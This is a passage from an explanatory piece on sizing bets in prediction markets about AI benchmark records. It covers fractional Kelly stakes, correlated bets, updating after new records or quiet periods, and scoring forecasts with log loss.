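Staking 53% is very risky for an estimate this uncertain. A bettor with $1,000 would gain $94 by winning and lose $533 by losing. Overestimating the advantage also does more damage than underestimating it. Meister uses a model of repeated coin flips to show how misjudging the odds and choosing the wrong stake affect growth. The next table does the same for the No contract at 0.85, before any corrections:

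| Share of bankroll staked | Growth per bet if Yes has a 7% chance | Growth per bet if Yes has an 11.6% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (full Kelly for 7%) | 3.1% | −0.9% |
| 27% (half) | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 13% (a quarter) | 1.2% | 0.4% |

A bettor who stakes 53% of their bankroll when the true chance is 11.6% will lose money in the long run, even though each bet is favourable. Staking half as much gives up a third of the growth if the 7% estimate is right, but still makes money if the true chance is 11.6%. This is why most bettors use a fraction of the Kelly stake.

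Beygelzimer and colleagues give another justification. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is exactly the same as staking the full amount with a revised probability of

λp + (1 − λ)q

Half Kelly therefore means giving equal weight to one's own estimate and the market's. Here the average of 0.93 and 0.85 is 0.89, and (0.89 − 0.85)/0.15 is again 27%. If a bettor's evidence is equivalent to t past cases and the market's to t′, the weight λ on the bettor's estimate should be t/(t + t′). Someone with eight past records, betting against a market whose price seems to reflect the equivalent of 24, should stake a quarter of the Kelly amount. A bettor who has already averaged the estimate with the price should not reduce the stake again for the same reason.

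If the estimate for Yes is above the price, the same formula gives the stake on Yes. With an estimate of 20% and a price of 0.15, the stake is (0.20 − 0.15)/0.85, or about 6% of the bankroll.

### Linked bets

The formula assumes one bet at a time, but bets on AI records often win or lose together. Suppose a No contract on a second exam also costs 0.85, with the same 7% chance of Yes. If the exams are independent, the best stake is about 45% of the bankroll on each. If one model release would break either both thresholds or neither, the two bets amount to a single bet, and the best stake is 27% on each. The true figure lies between these, but starting from the lower one is safer for exams that depend on the same few companies.

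With more than two bets, it helps to list a few possible events, such as a much stronger model from one company, and add up the losses each would cause across all the bets. Someone who has bet No on five science exams could lose most of the bankroll after a single model release. Reducing all five stakes would limit that loss, as would a Yes bet on a related exam, if its price is fair.

Questions about different thresholds on the same benchmark are linked even more tightly. A record of 90% is also a record of at least 85%, so Yes at 85% should never cost less than Yes at 90%. Suppose Yes at 85% costs 0.20 and No at 90% costs 0.75. Buying both costs 0.95 and pays 2 if the record ends at or above 85% but below 90%, and 1 otherwise. Fees or lost interest could use up the 0.05 profit, which is guaranteed only if both questions use the same source, deadline and rules.

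### After a new record or a quiet period

A new record doesn't always raise the chance of reaching a higher threshold. In the example, the record starts at 80%, after four improvements at a rate of two a year, and the chance that a single jump takes it to 90% within a year is about 5%. Suppose it reaches 85% after three months. The remaining gain falls from 0.81 to 0.46 in log-odds, and the chance that a single jump covers it in the next nine months is about 9%. If the record reaches only 82%, the chance falls slightly, to about 4.5%, because a quarter of the year has passed and the next gain is likely to be a little smaller.

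A period without records lowers the chance of reaching a given score before a deadline, mainly because less time remains. After six records in three years, the average rate under the gamma prior was 1.75 a year. Six more months without a record reduce it to 1.56, which lowers the chance of at least one record in the following six months only from 56% to 52%. But the chance of a single jump to a score of 90% before the deadline falls to about 2%, mostly because half the year is gone.

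A forecaster should lower the rate further if several strong models took the test during the quiet period and none beat the record, since long stretches without a record tend to continue. If nobody submitted anything, the lack of a new record is weak evidence. The MATH result of June 2022 is also a reason not to treat a market as settled before its last day.

After each update, the bettor should apply the formula again with the new probability and the current price, ignoring what the contract originally cost. If No has risen from 0.85 to 0.97 and the estimate for Yes is now 3%, holding No has no further expected profit. Selling locks in the gain and frees the money for another bet.

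### Scoring the forecasts

A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount can judge the quality of the forecasts from the bankroll. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that each win multiplies the bankroll by p/q and each loss multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the forecast probability that the contract pays out and q is its price. For the No contract at 0.85, with p at 93%, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1.09 and a loss multiplies it by 0.47.

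Forecasters can therefore test whether their estimates would have made money without placing any bets. They write down their estimate and the market price at the same moment, and later add up the log loss for each. Log loss is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. If the market's total is lower, betting the full Kelly amount would have lost money. A No forecast of 93% has a log loss of 0.07 if it is right and 2.66 if it is wrong. At 99.9%, the log loss of a wrong forecast is 6.9, which is why capping extreme probabilities helps.

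Scores on unlikely events take many forecasts to become informative. Someone who keeps saying 7% when the true chance is 11.6% would need about 200 independent forecasts before the share that come true is likely to be two standard errors from 7%, and few people will ever bet on that many benchmarks.

Forecasting the whole range of possible scores gives useful feedback sooner. The forecaster records the percentile where each result fell, as Steinhardt did. About half of the results should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles, with a quarter on each side. In the Metaculus tournament, 15 of 32 were above the 75th, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But several of those questions were about the same benchmarks, so the evidence is weaker than 32 independent results would be. Results that depend on one model release should likewise count together as a single forecast.

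*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a separate record for each type of forecaster. An individual can similarly record the raw base rate, the corrected estimate, and the market price for every question. If the corrected estimates keep scoring worse than the raw base rates, the forecaster should make smaller corrections.
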